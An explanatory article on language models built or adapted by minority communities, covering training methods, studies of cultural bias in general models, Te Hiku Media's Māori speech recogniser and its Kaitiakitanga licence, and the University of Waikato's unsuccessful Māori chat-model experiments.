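# Community-built language models and the preservation of minority ways of life

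## What a community-built language model is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. A community-built language model is one whose data, training or rules of use are at least partly controlled by the people it serves, such as an Indigenous nation, a religious community or the speakers of a regional language. Tanner and Kerry (2025) report in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* that at least 40% of the world's 6,700 languages are endangered. The builders of these models worry about what happens to a language, and to the life people lead in it, when so much reading, writing and asking goes through machines that work best in English. Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) write in *Agaram 2.5B* that their Tamil model grew out of a similar worry. Kumaresan's nephews and nieces will grow up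 asking machines questions, and he wanted them to be able to ask in Tamil.

Almost all community-built language models start from a general model that someone else built, usually an outside company. This is called the *base model*, and the community changes what it has the resources to change.

### How a model is made, and which parts a community can reach

*Pretraining* comes first and costs most. The model starts out as billions of random numbers, called parameters. The developers run a vast body of text through it, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Nobody labels the text, and the model picks up grammar, facts and habits of judgement from it. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, put the cost of a mid-sized model at the Italian firm Engineering Group at about €500,000, or 250,000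 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time. Pretraining took 235,000 of those hours, and all the fine-tuning and alignment took 4,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a smaller share for pretraining, about 47 days against 9 days of later training, but on a cluster of 1,024 high-end GPUs.

Cost alone no longer rules out pretraining for a small group. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch for about $5,090. Its developers had more than 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, however, which is far more than small languages have. Kumaresan and his two collaborators spent about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services on Agaram, a Tamil model, and a smaller predecessor. Although Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, they could find only 16 to 19 billion tokens of distinct text and had to train on it repeatedly. Agaram translates well for its size and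 chats in Tamil, but it scores near chance on tests of knowledge. When testers asked for a couplet from the Thirukkural, a classic of Tamil literature, it declined over three turns and later gave couplet 391 but numbered it 108.

Most projects therefore start with *continued pretraining*, in which they take a finished base model and train it further on plain text in their own language or tradition. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew models, gives the usual reason, that repeating the original training would be very expensive. A few hundred million tokens can make a difference. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gathered 784 million tokens and used them to train two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Much of the text was standard written Chinese and web fiction, because people seldom write Cantonese in formal settings. The models picked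 up local knowledge and Cantonese vocabulary.

They could not yet hold a conversation, since a base model only continues text. Cheng and colleagues supplied that skill by arithmetic. Alibaba publishes both a base and a chat version of each model, so they subtracted one from the other and added the difference to their own:

θ(merged) = θ(continued) + (θ(chat) − θ(base))

where each θ is the full list of a model's parameters. This costs nothing to compute, and the smaller merged model beat Alibaba's own chat version on a Hong Kong benchmark. It also brought something along. Working through a sum about eggs, the merged model wrote its reasoning in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, where one character does duty for two different Cantonese words, "only" and the counting word for eggs. The answer was right. What the model had inherited here was a habit of language and no value judgement,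 but it is a clean sighting of how an adapted model carries its origins with it. Getting the models to reason in Cantonese took a further stage of training, which rewarded it, and that stage used far more computing time than any of the others.

*Fine-tuning* uses a much smaller set of examples, typically questions with model answers, to change how the model replies. Cost is hardly an obstacle at this stage. *Kakugo* (2026) puts the total cost of adapting a small model to a language with few written resources at under $50, which is possible because another model generates the training examples. A community that uses this method presumably gets the other model's standards for a good answer along with the grammar. This also applies to Agaram, despite its home-grown pretraining, because outside models wrote the generated replies in its fine-tuning data. One volunteer wrote 200 examples by hand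 for the earlier version, and the final set has 222,662 records.

*Preference data* take less effort to produce, because judging is quicker than writing. A member reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers like it. For the smaller Cantonese model, the preference stage took 14 GPU hours. A community's judgement can shape the model directly at this stage, so it matters which members do the marking. If neither answer is one that an elder would give, the model learns little from the pair about what an elder would say.

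Two methods do not change the model's parameters. In *retrieval*, software looks up passages in a library the community has chosen and gives them to the model with the question. This requires good texts and permission to use them, and oral traditions may have few texts. How the passages are interpreted and what is emphasized still depend on the base model. *Instructions in the prompt* ("answer as a married woman from Imo State would") are free and take a minute to write, but the Igbo results below suggest they are the weakest of all the methods.

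### Language, values and practices

People who want a culture to survive may want to preserve its language, its values or its practices. A language consists of a vocabulary, a grammar, a script and a set of sounds. Values are what members believe to be right or important. Practices are what members do, and someone has to show them how. *From bagpipes to salt-making, UNESCO honours endangered culture passed down through generations* (UN News, 2025) describes this heritage as living practices "that communities pass on from one generation to the next". It has had its own treaty, UNESCO's *Convention Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage*, since 2003.

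The kola nut shows how much the three can differ. Among the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria, no serious gathering goes ahead without one. *Appraisal of Ọjị as the Epicenter of Hospitality in Igbo Cosmology* (Kanu and Ogbunkwu, 2024) describes the order of events. The host washes his hands and presents the nut in a carved bowl used only for this purpose. The eldest guest receives it and shows it round, and people may touch it as a sign of goodwill. The nut is then blessed, broken and shared. Refusing it declares distrust and stops the proceedings. The number of lobes also matters, and five stand for children and prosperity. At a large gathering, each family or village gets its own nut. A younger man standing in for his eldest takes the nut home to him and reports what people said.

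Suppose such a young man, at his first wedding as a stand-in, asks a chatbot in Igbo what he should do with the kola nut. It replies in perfect Igbo that kola is a traditional snack containing caffeine, that he should thank his host, and that he can share the nut equally among his friends. The answer preserves the language but not the values, because it leaves out the precedence of age, the trust between host and guest, and the ancestors whom the rite invites. The practice also fails, since the old man at home receives neither the nut nor the news. A better model could correct the answer. But if the young man can get a correct answer from a machine and no longer needs to ask his grandfather, they lose one of the occasions on which the grandfather passes on the custom, and no stage of training can prevent that.

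### What general models get wrong

The old argument for a separate model, that general ones could not handle the language, has weakened. Cheng and colleagues concede that the largest models now do well in a wide range of languages. They think local projects survive for other reasons, chiefly because people want to run a model on their own machines and keep its weights and data under local control. General models can still be less efficient in some languages. Kumaresan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a general model from 2024, needs 9.44 tokens for a Tamil word and 1.35 for an English one, so a Tamil conversation fills the model's context window about seven times as fast. Tanner and Kerry also raise the fear that a company will collect a people's recordings and keep the benefits. It is also unclear whether a model that can use a language captures anything about how its speakers live.

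*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated every society's average rating five times. For each scenario, the researchers then divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread in the survey. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimates vary as much between societies as the survey ratings do. The four models' average ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, and correcting for noise in the survey raised them only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

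The models also misplaced the differences between societies. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33, with much better results for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Within any one society, their estimates correlated at 0.83 or more with how its people ranked the scenarios. The models seem to apply one serviceable general standard of manners nearly everywhere. When the prompt named no society, the answers were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States in three cases, and to those for Australia in the fourth, with the United States second. The answers did not match the real American ratings especially closely, so by default a user gets something like the models' estimate of American norms.

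Asking in the local language helps somewhat. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the exercise for 16 societies and 30 scenarios with the survey's own translations, which removed between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of its variation to the real variation doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its average error fell by only 0.02 points on the five-point range. The largest reduction among the four models was 0.11. In a smaller test with four societies and their four languages, the added variation matched the real differences more closely in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either language, which is a concern for any community that shares a language with a larger neighbour.

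The survey is limited because its respondents were mostly students, although the students' averages hardly differed from the overall averages, and because newer models have since replaced all four it tested. It may also understate how poorly the models reflect minorities' norms, because it compares whole societies, and a small people's norms barely affect a national average.

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) studied a single people in more depth. They worked with native speakers to write 296 questions on family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. They asked eight models each question in English and in Igbo, with four answer options, then repeated 59 of the questions without options. An Igbo linguist scored the open answers from 0 to 2 on four dimensions: epistemic fidelity (whether the answer is true of Igbo life), representational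 richness (how much depth it has), linguistic quality, and pragmatic proficiency (whether it suits the situation).

| Model | Multiple choice, English (%) | Multiple choice, all Igbo (%) | Open answers: fidelity (0–2) | Open answers: linguistic quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2 | 98.1 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 91.1 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 86.6 | 0.07 | 1.94 |
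| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5 | 74.4 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 46.1 | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Lite | 96.8 | 64.8 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 51.5 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (many blank answers) | 73.0 | 28.7 | 0.04 | 1.35 |

On the 59 shared questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by far the best model, scored 97.2% and 26%. For most of the models, fidelity was as poor in English as in Igbo, so the problem was missing knowledge rather than translation. Gemini was the exception, and its fidelity score rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when both the instruction and the question were in Igbo. AfriqueQwen, a Qwen model adapted for African languages, scored barely higher on fidelity than general models. Uzor and colleagues call the pattern "fluent but foreign", a phrase they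 take from Agarwal and colleagues' test of Indian models. Adding personas to the prompt, from a teenage boy to a professor, made little difference to the stronger models' multiple-choice scores but lowered AfriqueQwen's by 5.5 points.

The multiple-choice scores are probably too high for every model. One question concerns a proverb about sharing first by extended family and then by household, and a wrong option offers equal individual portions for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism", which a reader could rule out without knowing any Igbo person. The scores for open answers may be too low. A single linguist gave them all and was told to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The marks for fidelity and richness are identical on every answer, so there are effectively three dimensions rather than four. Most of the models were also well behind the best by October 2026. Still, strict marking can't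 explain the whole gap between the multiple-choice and open scores. Gemini, acting as an automatic judge of the other seven models, agreed closely with the linguist on language but gave an average fidelity of 0.57 where the linguist gave 0.05. For now, a community that wants to know whether a model has its customs right will have to pay its own people to read the answers.

### Who builds these models

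The builders of a language model decide which texts to include, who marks the model's answers and whether to release it, and different builders answer to different people for those decisions. A *community organisation* answers to its own members. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, turned down a translation company that wanted its annotated recordings and wrote its own licences. A *university* answers to funders and academic reviewers, and to the community only as far as its researchers choose or its rules require. The University of São Paulo and IBM paused a writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, after concerns arose about exposing the language online, but that decision rested with the project leaders.

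A *company* answers to its owners and customers. Meta's translation model NLLB-200 covers 200 languages, more than any small local organization could, and the company has since invited communities to contribute speech and text for further free models. Tanner and Kerry find it unclear whether contributors will be able to access the collected data. (Their employer, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Meta and IBM.) A *state* answers to its voters, among whom a minority is by definition outnumbered, but it can fund work that the market would not. Norway's government funds spellcheckers and translation tools that native speakers developed for the Sámi languages.

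A *regional model* is one that a company or state makes for a whole country or language area, and the people who speak the language may have no part in governing it. EngGPT2 is a regional model that Engineering Group controls and presents as a contribution to European sovereignty. Agaram is harder to classify because its three makers mention no affiliation with a Tamil institution, but they chose its name through a public poll that drew 226 replies and reworked the fine-tuning after watching strangers use an early version for four days.

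## Te Hiku Media's Māori speech models and their licence

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, turned down a translation company and wrote its own licences. It is a very clear example of a community organisation, as it belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes). *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a release from the country's public broadcaster, RNZ, lists them as Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngai Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. The station's best-known model is a speech recogniser, which turns spoken Māori into text. Because a recogniser doesn't hold conversations or give advice, it raises fewer questions than a chatbot about whose values it carries, but just as many about who controls it.

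### From cassettes to a recogniser

Te Hiku had an archive of recordings but no good way to search it. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the community's elders agreed at a meeting in 2013 that the station's recordings should go online instead of staying "on cassettes in boxes". The big video and audio platforms require uploaders to sign over certain rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). It holds about 1,000 hours of speech by native speakers of *te reo Māori*, the Māori language, some of them born in the late nineteenth century. Transcribing the recordings by hand would have taken more time than the small staff had, so in 2016 the station turned to automatic speech recognition.

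A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. Elders came to the station to read phrases aloud, but this produced too little speech and too narrow a range of voices. Te Hiku then ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"), with a grand prize of $5,000. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), roughly 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings in ten days, or 310 hours of speech with matching text. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator, recorded 4,000 phrases herself. She recalled the station's promise to contributors: "We look after it, but you still own your audio".

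The first recogniser used DeepSpeech, an open-source design from Mozilla. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, explains that Te Hiku's staff trained it on nearly 400 hours of speech. They later moved to Conformer, a newer design in NVIDIA's open-source NeMo toolkit, and trained that model from scratch on their own data. They therefore took only the network design and the training code from outside. Unlike most community-built text models, the current recogniser does not start from a base model trained by another organisation.

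Te Hiku could do this because a speech recogniser for two languages can be small. Theirs has 120 million parameters, while the larger versions of Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that covers dozens of languages, have 1,550 million. The work still needed powerful hardware, and MIT Technology Review reports that the station bought its main computer at a 50% discount.

### What 92% accuracy means

NVIDIA, which makes the chips and the toolkit, puts the recogniser's accuracy at 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, but does not name a test for either figure. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, gave the same 92% in the release from RNZ, so Te Hiku almost certainly measured that figure itself.

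Engineers usually score a recogniser by its *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the model got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. An accuracy of 92% presumably means a word error rate of 8%, or about one error in every twelve words. For mixed speech, the rate would be nearly one in five. The station's technical papers give a slightly higher error rate. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. That is good enough for finding a story in an archive, but a quotation from an elder would still need to be checked against the recording.

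The 10% comes from Te Taumata, a test that Te Hiku made itself. It contains about 89,000 words from 37 speakers, with separate parts for different kinds of speech. Duncan and colleagues think the most important part is the one with four native speakers born before 1930, who learnt Māori largely without English in the home. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and people who switch between languages mid-sentence. Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the language community's sovereignty over it, so nobody outside can check the score.

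Duncan and colleagues criticise FLEURS, a public alternative. Its sentences are translations from Wikipedia, and one translator used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight, for heavy traffic. There seem to be only four readers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly. As Te Hiku's model improved on speech from old native speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS.

In *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, ElevenLabs claims a word error rate of 3.1% on FLEURS, less than a third of Te Hiku's 10%. The two figures come from different tests, and a model could do very well on read-aloud Wikipedia and badly on an old man's spoken memories of the war. Duncan and colleagues tested several versions of Whisper and a model from Meta on Te Taumata, and Jones says that Te Hiku's tools beat those of the major technology companies. Those comparisons are at least two years old. Te Hiku could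 settle the matter without giving up its recordings by running the current commercial systems on Te Taumata and publishing the scores.

### The licence, clause by clause

*Kaitiaki* means roughly guardian, protector or custodian, and *kaitiakitanga* is the guardianship itself. The idea rests on a view of information that differs from that of ordinary property law. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who treats information as a living *taonga* (treasure) with its own genealogy and sacredness, which people look after but do not own. A guardian in this sense has duties to the people whose treasure it is, including those not yet born.

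Te Hiku turned this into a family of licences, which it publishes in its Kaitiakitanga-License repository on GitHub. The central one is Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the interface through which other people's software can send in audio and get text back. Papa Reo is Te Hiku's language technology programme. The licence opens by allowing people access so long as their intentions align with *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the interface, while users remain the guardians of any recordings they send in. Users may let Te Hiku learn from a recording if the customs attached to it allow.

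The licence also bars several uses. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists them as surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. The last item is so broad that a user would need Te Hiku's view to know what it covers. Te Hiku also calls the document "a living license" that will change as necessary, so users cannot be sure of next year's terms.

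Two of Te Hiku Media's other products have their own versions of the licence. One is Kaituhi, a transcription service. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload recordings remain guardians of them and can share them within their own organisation, but may not use the service to build Māori data sets or language models. On a plain reading, an iwi that transcribed its own elders with Kaituhi would need Te Hiku's agreement before it trained a speech recogniser on the transcripts.

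Te Hiku Media chose nearly the opposite arrangement for Rongo, a pronunciation app. The app processes everything on the user's phone and sends nothing back by default. If a learner chooses to share recordings, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of those recordings, the scores the app gave and a record of the learner's progress. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. A person can therefore own a recording, as the campaign promised, while someone else manages it.

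Te Hiku itself decides on requests. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) explains that its small team cannot answer everyone and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those committed to supporting them. The licences set out no application or appeal procedure. The main check on the team is that Te Hiku answers to trustees from the five iwi, which gives some protection to people in the Far North and much less to Māori elsewhere.

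Te Hiku gives permission to particular people after considering what they want to do. An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance, for any purpose, usually on light conditions such as keeping the author's name attached, so the author cannot turn away a company or an army. Others may copy or use the text of Te Hiku's licence only with its approval. A New Zealand government lab asked for that approval, and Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* now makes the Kaitiakitanga License the default for the lab's cultural content.

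### What enforces it

Te Hiku can enforce the licence on people who want to use the interface. Kukutai reports that they must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for any of the prohibited purposes, so misuse would be a breach of contract. Te Hiku can also refuse them access. Any company that sells software has these powers.

The licence adds very little protection against someone who never signed anything. A licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid, so a use that is already legal needs no licence. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, says in its terms that they do not regulate uses that an exception to copyright already allows. An earlier Indigenous project ran into a related difficulty. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* recounts how its founders began designing licences for traditional knowledge in 2008, then found that communities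 were mostly worried about heritage material in which they did not hold the copyright. The project turned instead to labels, which tell users what a community expects but have no legal force.

Te Hiku is better placed because it recorded much of its archive itself, but copyright protects a recording and not the language in it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise group privacy. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports such claims, but Te Kotahi Research Institute's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) point out that it creates no direct way to enforce them. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

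The licence seems to work best between parties who already want to behave well. In December 2023 RNZ signed an agreement to let Te Hiku train its tools on old radio recordings, the first time the broadcaster had opened its archive for AI development. Ngā Taonga, the national sound and film archive that looks after the recordings, then consulted Māori. The resulting conditions are similar to those Te Hiku sets for others. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, and Te Hiku may use only material already broadcast and only in ways the parties have agreed. The conditions also require a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use.

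### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but more than three times as much audio as Te Hiku had for its first model.

Te Hiku's staff published a reply, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Its central questions, which Willison (2023) quotes in a blog post of the same title, are where the builders of such systems got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result to the world. Jones told RNZ, in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that generative AI "can absolutely assist" in reviving a language,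 but he was concerned that a non-Māori organisation had released a speech model using Māori.

Once Whisper had been trained on Māori, people outside OpenAI could do little to remove the language. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used and then retraining Whisper without the language. A developer replied that only OpenAI could retrain it, because only OpenAI had the training data. Whisper predicts which language it is hearing before it transcribes, so he suggested that users set the probability of "Māori" to zero. This stops a user's own copy from transcribing in Māori, but it doesn't remove what the model learnt or change any other copy. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, answered that his side did not want the data, but wanted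 to know what it was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

The licence did not help, because it binds people who ask Te Hiku for access, and OpenAI did not need to ask. OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 1,381 hours were Te Hiku's. A scraper can collect only the recordings it can reach, so the elders' decision in 2013 and the later choice of a separate platform probably protected more of the archive than any licence could.

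### The case for open release

OpenAI presented Whisper as "a foundation for building useful applications" and for further research. Releasing it openly has considerable advantages. A Māori speaker with no connection to Te Hiku can download it for free. An iwi that prefers not to send its recordings to Kaitāia can run Whisper on a laptop and keep the files to itself. Independent researchers can examine its mistakes, which they cannot easily do with a model behind an application process. Te Hiku has itself benefited from openness, since it built its recognisers with free code from Mozilla and NVIDIA. Mahelona credits NVIDIA's NeMo with making them bilingual.

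According to a summary by the website Best of AI, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on Māori and New Zealand English and cut its errors considerably, but declined to deploy the result on ethical grounds. If so, the station turned down a working base model because of how OpenAI had obtained the training data.

In its licence, Te Hiku answers the open-source argument by saying that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods. It argues that opening the tools and data would mainly help those who already have money and computers, and would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". Its use of free software is consistent with this, because NVIDIA loses little by sharing a toolkit that runs on its chips, whereas a voice archive holds recordings of people's grandparents.

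The argument predicted fairly well who would profit, as ElevenLabs now offers Māori as one of 99 languages. It is less convincing as a reply to a Māori developer in Auckland who has the skills and the computer but lacks only permission. Large companies have added Māori to their products anyway, so most of the licence's burden falls on the people who respect it. Te Hiku could reduce that burden by publishing how it decides whether to grant permission and how long a decision takes.

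### How a standard dialect gets in

A speech recogniser needs a way to spell the words it transcribes, and it can favour one way of speaking over another. General chatbots already lean towards a single form of Māori. IEEE Spectrum's article *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) notes that ChatGPT writes the standardised te reo used in schools and on national television.

Te Hiku nearly did a similar thing to its own region. In standard Māori, the *wh* in *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like an English f. Native speakers in the Far North commonly say "hakarongo", though everyone spells it *whakarongo*, and Te Hiku's early models had always handled this pronunciation. The engineers then trained a new version to fix a fault that dropped text when one speaker took over from another. The new version largely fixed this and lowered the word error rate. But Te Hiku's language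 specialists found *whakamua* (forward) written in the transcripts as "haka mua", a meaningless phrase that translates roughly as "dance front".

Leoni and colleagues suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English audio that the team had added to make the model bilingual. Words such as "happy" train a model to write an h wherever the sound occurs. The specialists refused to release the new version despite its better score. The engineers then added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori campaign, with many regional voices, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. That solved the problem well enough for release and lowered the error rate again. The same version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence, but the specialists let that error wait because the result was still grammatical.

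English spelling habits entered through data that Te Hiku had chosen for a sensible reason, not through an outside model, so training from scratch doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid them. The average word error rate didn't reveal the problem because a lost dialect form counts the same as any other error. The safeguard was two or three people who knew how their elders talk and had the authority to stop a release.

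Te Hiku also deliberately builds its own preferences into the model. Duncan and colleagues accept slightly worse results for bilingual speech and for younger people who learnt Māori as children, often in immersion schools, in return for better results for older native speakers. Jones told NIRS's *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive* that one goal is to remove the influence of English on Māori, and he distinguishes natural change in a language from "white assimilation". In a transcription service, this preference means a young speaker has to make a few extra corrections. In Rongo, where the model scores pronunciation, a learner's accent could be marked wrong even though most people her age share it. Duncan and colleagues also admit that Te Taumata leans towards the speech of the Far North. An iwi from another region could fairly make the same complaint about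 Te Hiku that Te Hiku makes about general models, though on a much smaller scale.

### Money and new partners, to 2026

Papa Reo depends on state funding from the business ministry's Strategic Science Investment Fund, in a seven-year grant that began in 2020 and is due to end by 2027. It was the only project outside a university to win money in that round. Earlier governments suppressed the Māori language for decades. The licence keeps recordings away from companies, but it does not replace the grant. Papa Reo also aims to serve other languages. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities could build their own speech tools, and Native Hawaiian and Mohawk groups have begun similar projects.

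The law has changed less than the technology. In 2026 the New Zealand Human Rights Commission was still urging the country, in *AI and Digital Technologies*, to treat Māori data sovereignty as the foundation of any national approach to AI. In late November Craig was still warning Māori against giving data to companies that "don't care about us". Other Māori-led projects have meanwhile started, including a voice project at the University of Waikato described in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (2026).

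A partnership reported in August 2026, which does not include Te Hiku, goes beyond speech. Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* names the partners as Toitū AI, founded by Dan Te Whenua Walker, and Te Puna Ora o Mataatua. They plan AI grounded in tikanga for housing, health and family services, where it would help organisations analyse information and leave decisions to people. They have not described a model, but they will very probably have to start from somebody else's base model, because software that reads housing files needs general language ability that no radio archive can supply.

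## The University of Waikato's attempts at a Māori chat model

A team at the University of Waikato, in Hamilton, tried to build Māori text models on base models made by others. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes the experiments, which ran from about 2022 to mid-2024. The team wanted to know whether Māori could have a chat model that runs on local machines and is under Māori control. None of the chat models it trained was usable, but the paper prints many of their answers, so readers can often work out what went wrong.

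Commercial models already write good Māori, which the report calls both a milestone and a "critical loss of sovereignty" over the language. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) makes the same complaint about ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, whose fluency depends on text and audio that Māori communities and academics produced and companies scraped without permission. "We don't own the output," says Te Taka Keegan, a Waikato computer scientist who supplied some of the report's data. Māori speakers can use these models now or wait for one under Māori control, which may never be as good.

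### Gaming cards and translated text

The team kept its hardware and data on the Hamilton campus and worked mostly with consumer graphics cards, which have 11 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Pretraining a model was not feasible. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 data-centre GPUs, which would cost at least $400 million at the price the team quotes. Even an existing model with seven billion parameters would not fit on one of the team's consumer cards at 32 bits per parameter, because it would take up 28 gigabytes. The team reduced the memory needed with *quantization*, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, and *LoRA*, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. At four bits per parameter, Llama-2 7B needed about 6 gigabytes to answer questions and 14 to train.

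Good text was harder to find. The team gathered Māori Wikipedia articles, government documents, university theses, historic newspapers, parliamentary debates and the Māori Bible. A large public web collection was little help because its Māori was poor and much of the text was not Māori. The report does not list the Bible or the debates in the data for any training run, so they probably played little part.

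The team had no good set of Māori questions and answers for fine-tuning, so it used Google Translate on about 30% of Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. A native speaker judged this kind of translation poor. To teach the model about Māori life, the team also machine-translated the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles on Māori gods and iwi. It made more question-and-answer pairs from the theses by treating one sentence as the question and the next as the answer.

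### The failures and their causes

The Waikato team's earliest models had learnt almost nothing but English. The team trained one of them, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, on FLEURS, a dataset with only about 2,000 Māori sentences. The model then produced a jumble of real and invented words that kept returning to *te reo nui*, "the big language". This was due to both the base model and the small amount of training data.

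The team fine-tuned T5, a Google model, for translation, but the base model's tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces that a model works with, came from English text. It dropped vowels with macrons, so *tāngata* (people) came out as "tngata". Māori uses macrons to mark long vowels, and vowel length can change the word (*keke* is a cake and *kēkē* an armpit). More Māori text would not help unless someone also changed the tokeniser. mT5, a version trained on 101 languages including Māori, worked better. It kept the macrons, though it turned "these kits are yours" into something like "these treasures that follow".

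Falcon-7B, another English model, failed to recognise a request in Māori for a poem about Kirikiriroa, the Māori name for Hamilton. Instead, it wrote about a tourism business called Tuhia in a place called "Rotorkia". *Tuhia* means "write" and was the first word of the request. The team did not try to train Falcon in Māori.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 understood some Māori but always replied in English. The University of Waikato team fine-tuned it on the translated Alpaca data, the Wikipedia paragraphs, the thesis pairs and some English–Māori translations. The model then often replied in Māori, but its answers were not reliably factual. When asked about the Kīngitanga, the movement that installed the first Māori king in 1858, it described an invented "King's Crown", named in English, that displays the movement's glory and the king's wisdom. It correctly dated the Treaty of Waitangi to 1840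 but named the parties as the governments of India and Asia, instead of the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

The training data seem to be the main cause. The model learned from them to produce Māori sentences, but they probably contained very little about the Kīngitanga, so it used what English texts associate with kings instead. Mistral 7B, which the team fine-tuned only on English Alpaca, gave a recognisable account of the movement in English, although it named the second king as the founder.

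Some answers got stuck repeating one word. When asked what school is good for, the fine-tuned Llama-2 began a sensible sentence and then wrote *momo* ("kind") dozens of times. When no next word is clearly the most probable, a model tends to copy its recent output, and each repetition makes another more likely. Poor fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 8B got stuck on *kākāhē* in the same way without any fine-tuning by the team. The most likely cause is that both base models were trained on too little Māori text.

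The team continued pretraining InternLM2, a Chinese model, on the theses and then fine-tuned it. The resulting model translated questions instead of answering them. When the team asked it to write a *karakia* (a prayer or incantation) to open a meeting, it replied "send us a prayer for the general meeting". The team suspected that the continued pretraining had erased the model's ability to reason. But the team also trained two versions of Google's small Gemma model, and the version without continued pretraining sometimes translated questions too. The translation pairs in the fine-tuning data are a more likely cause, since they had taught all three models to respond to a sentence in one language with its translation in the other.

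### Retrieval in a language the search cannot read

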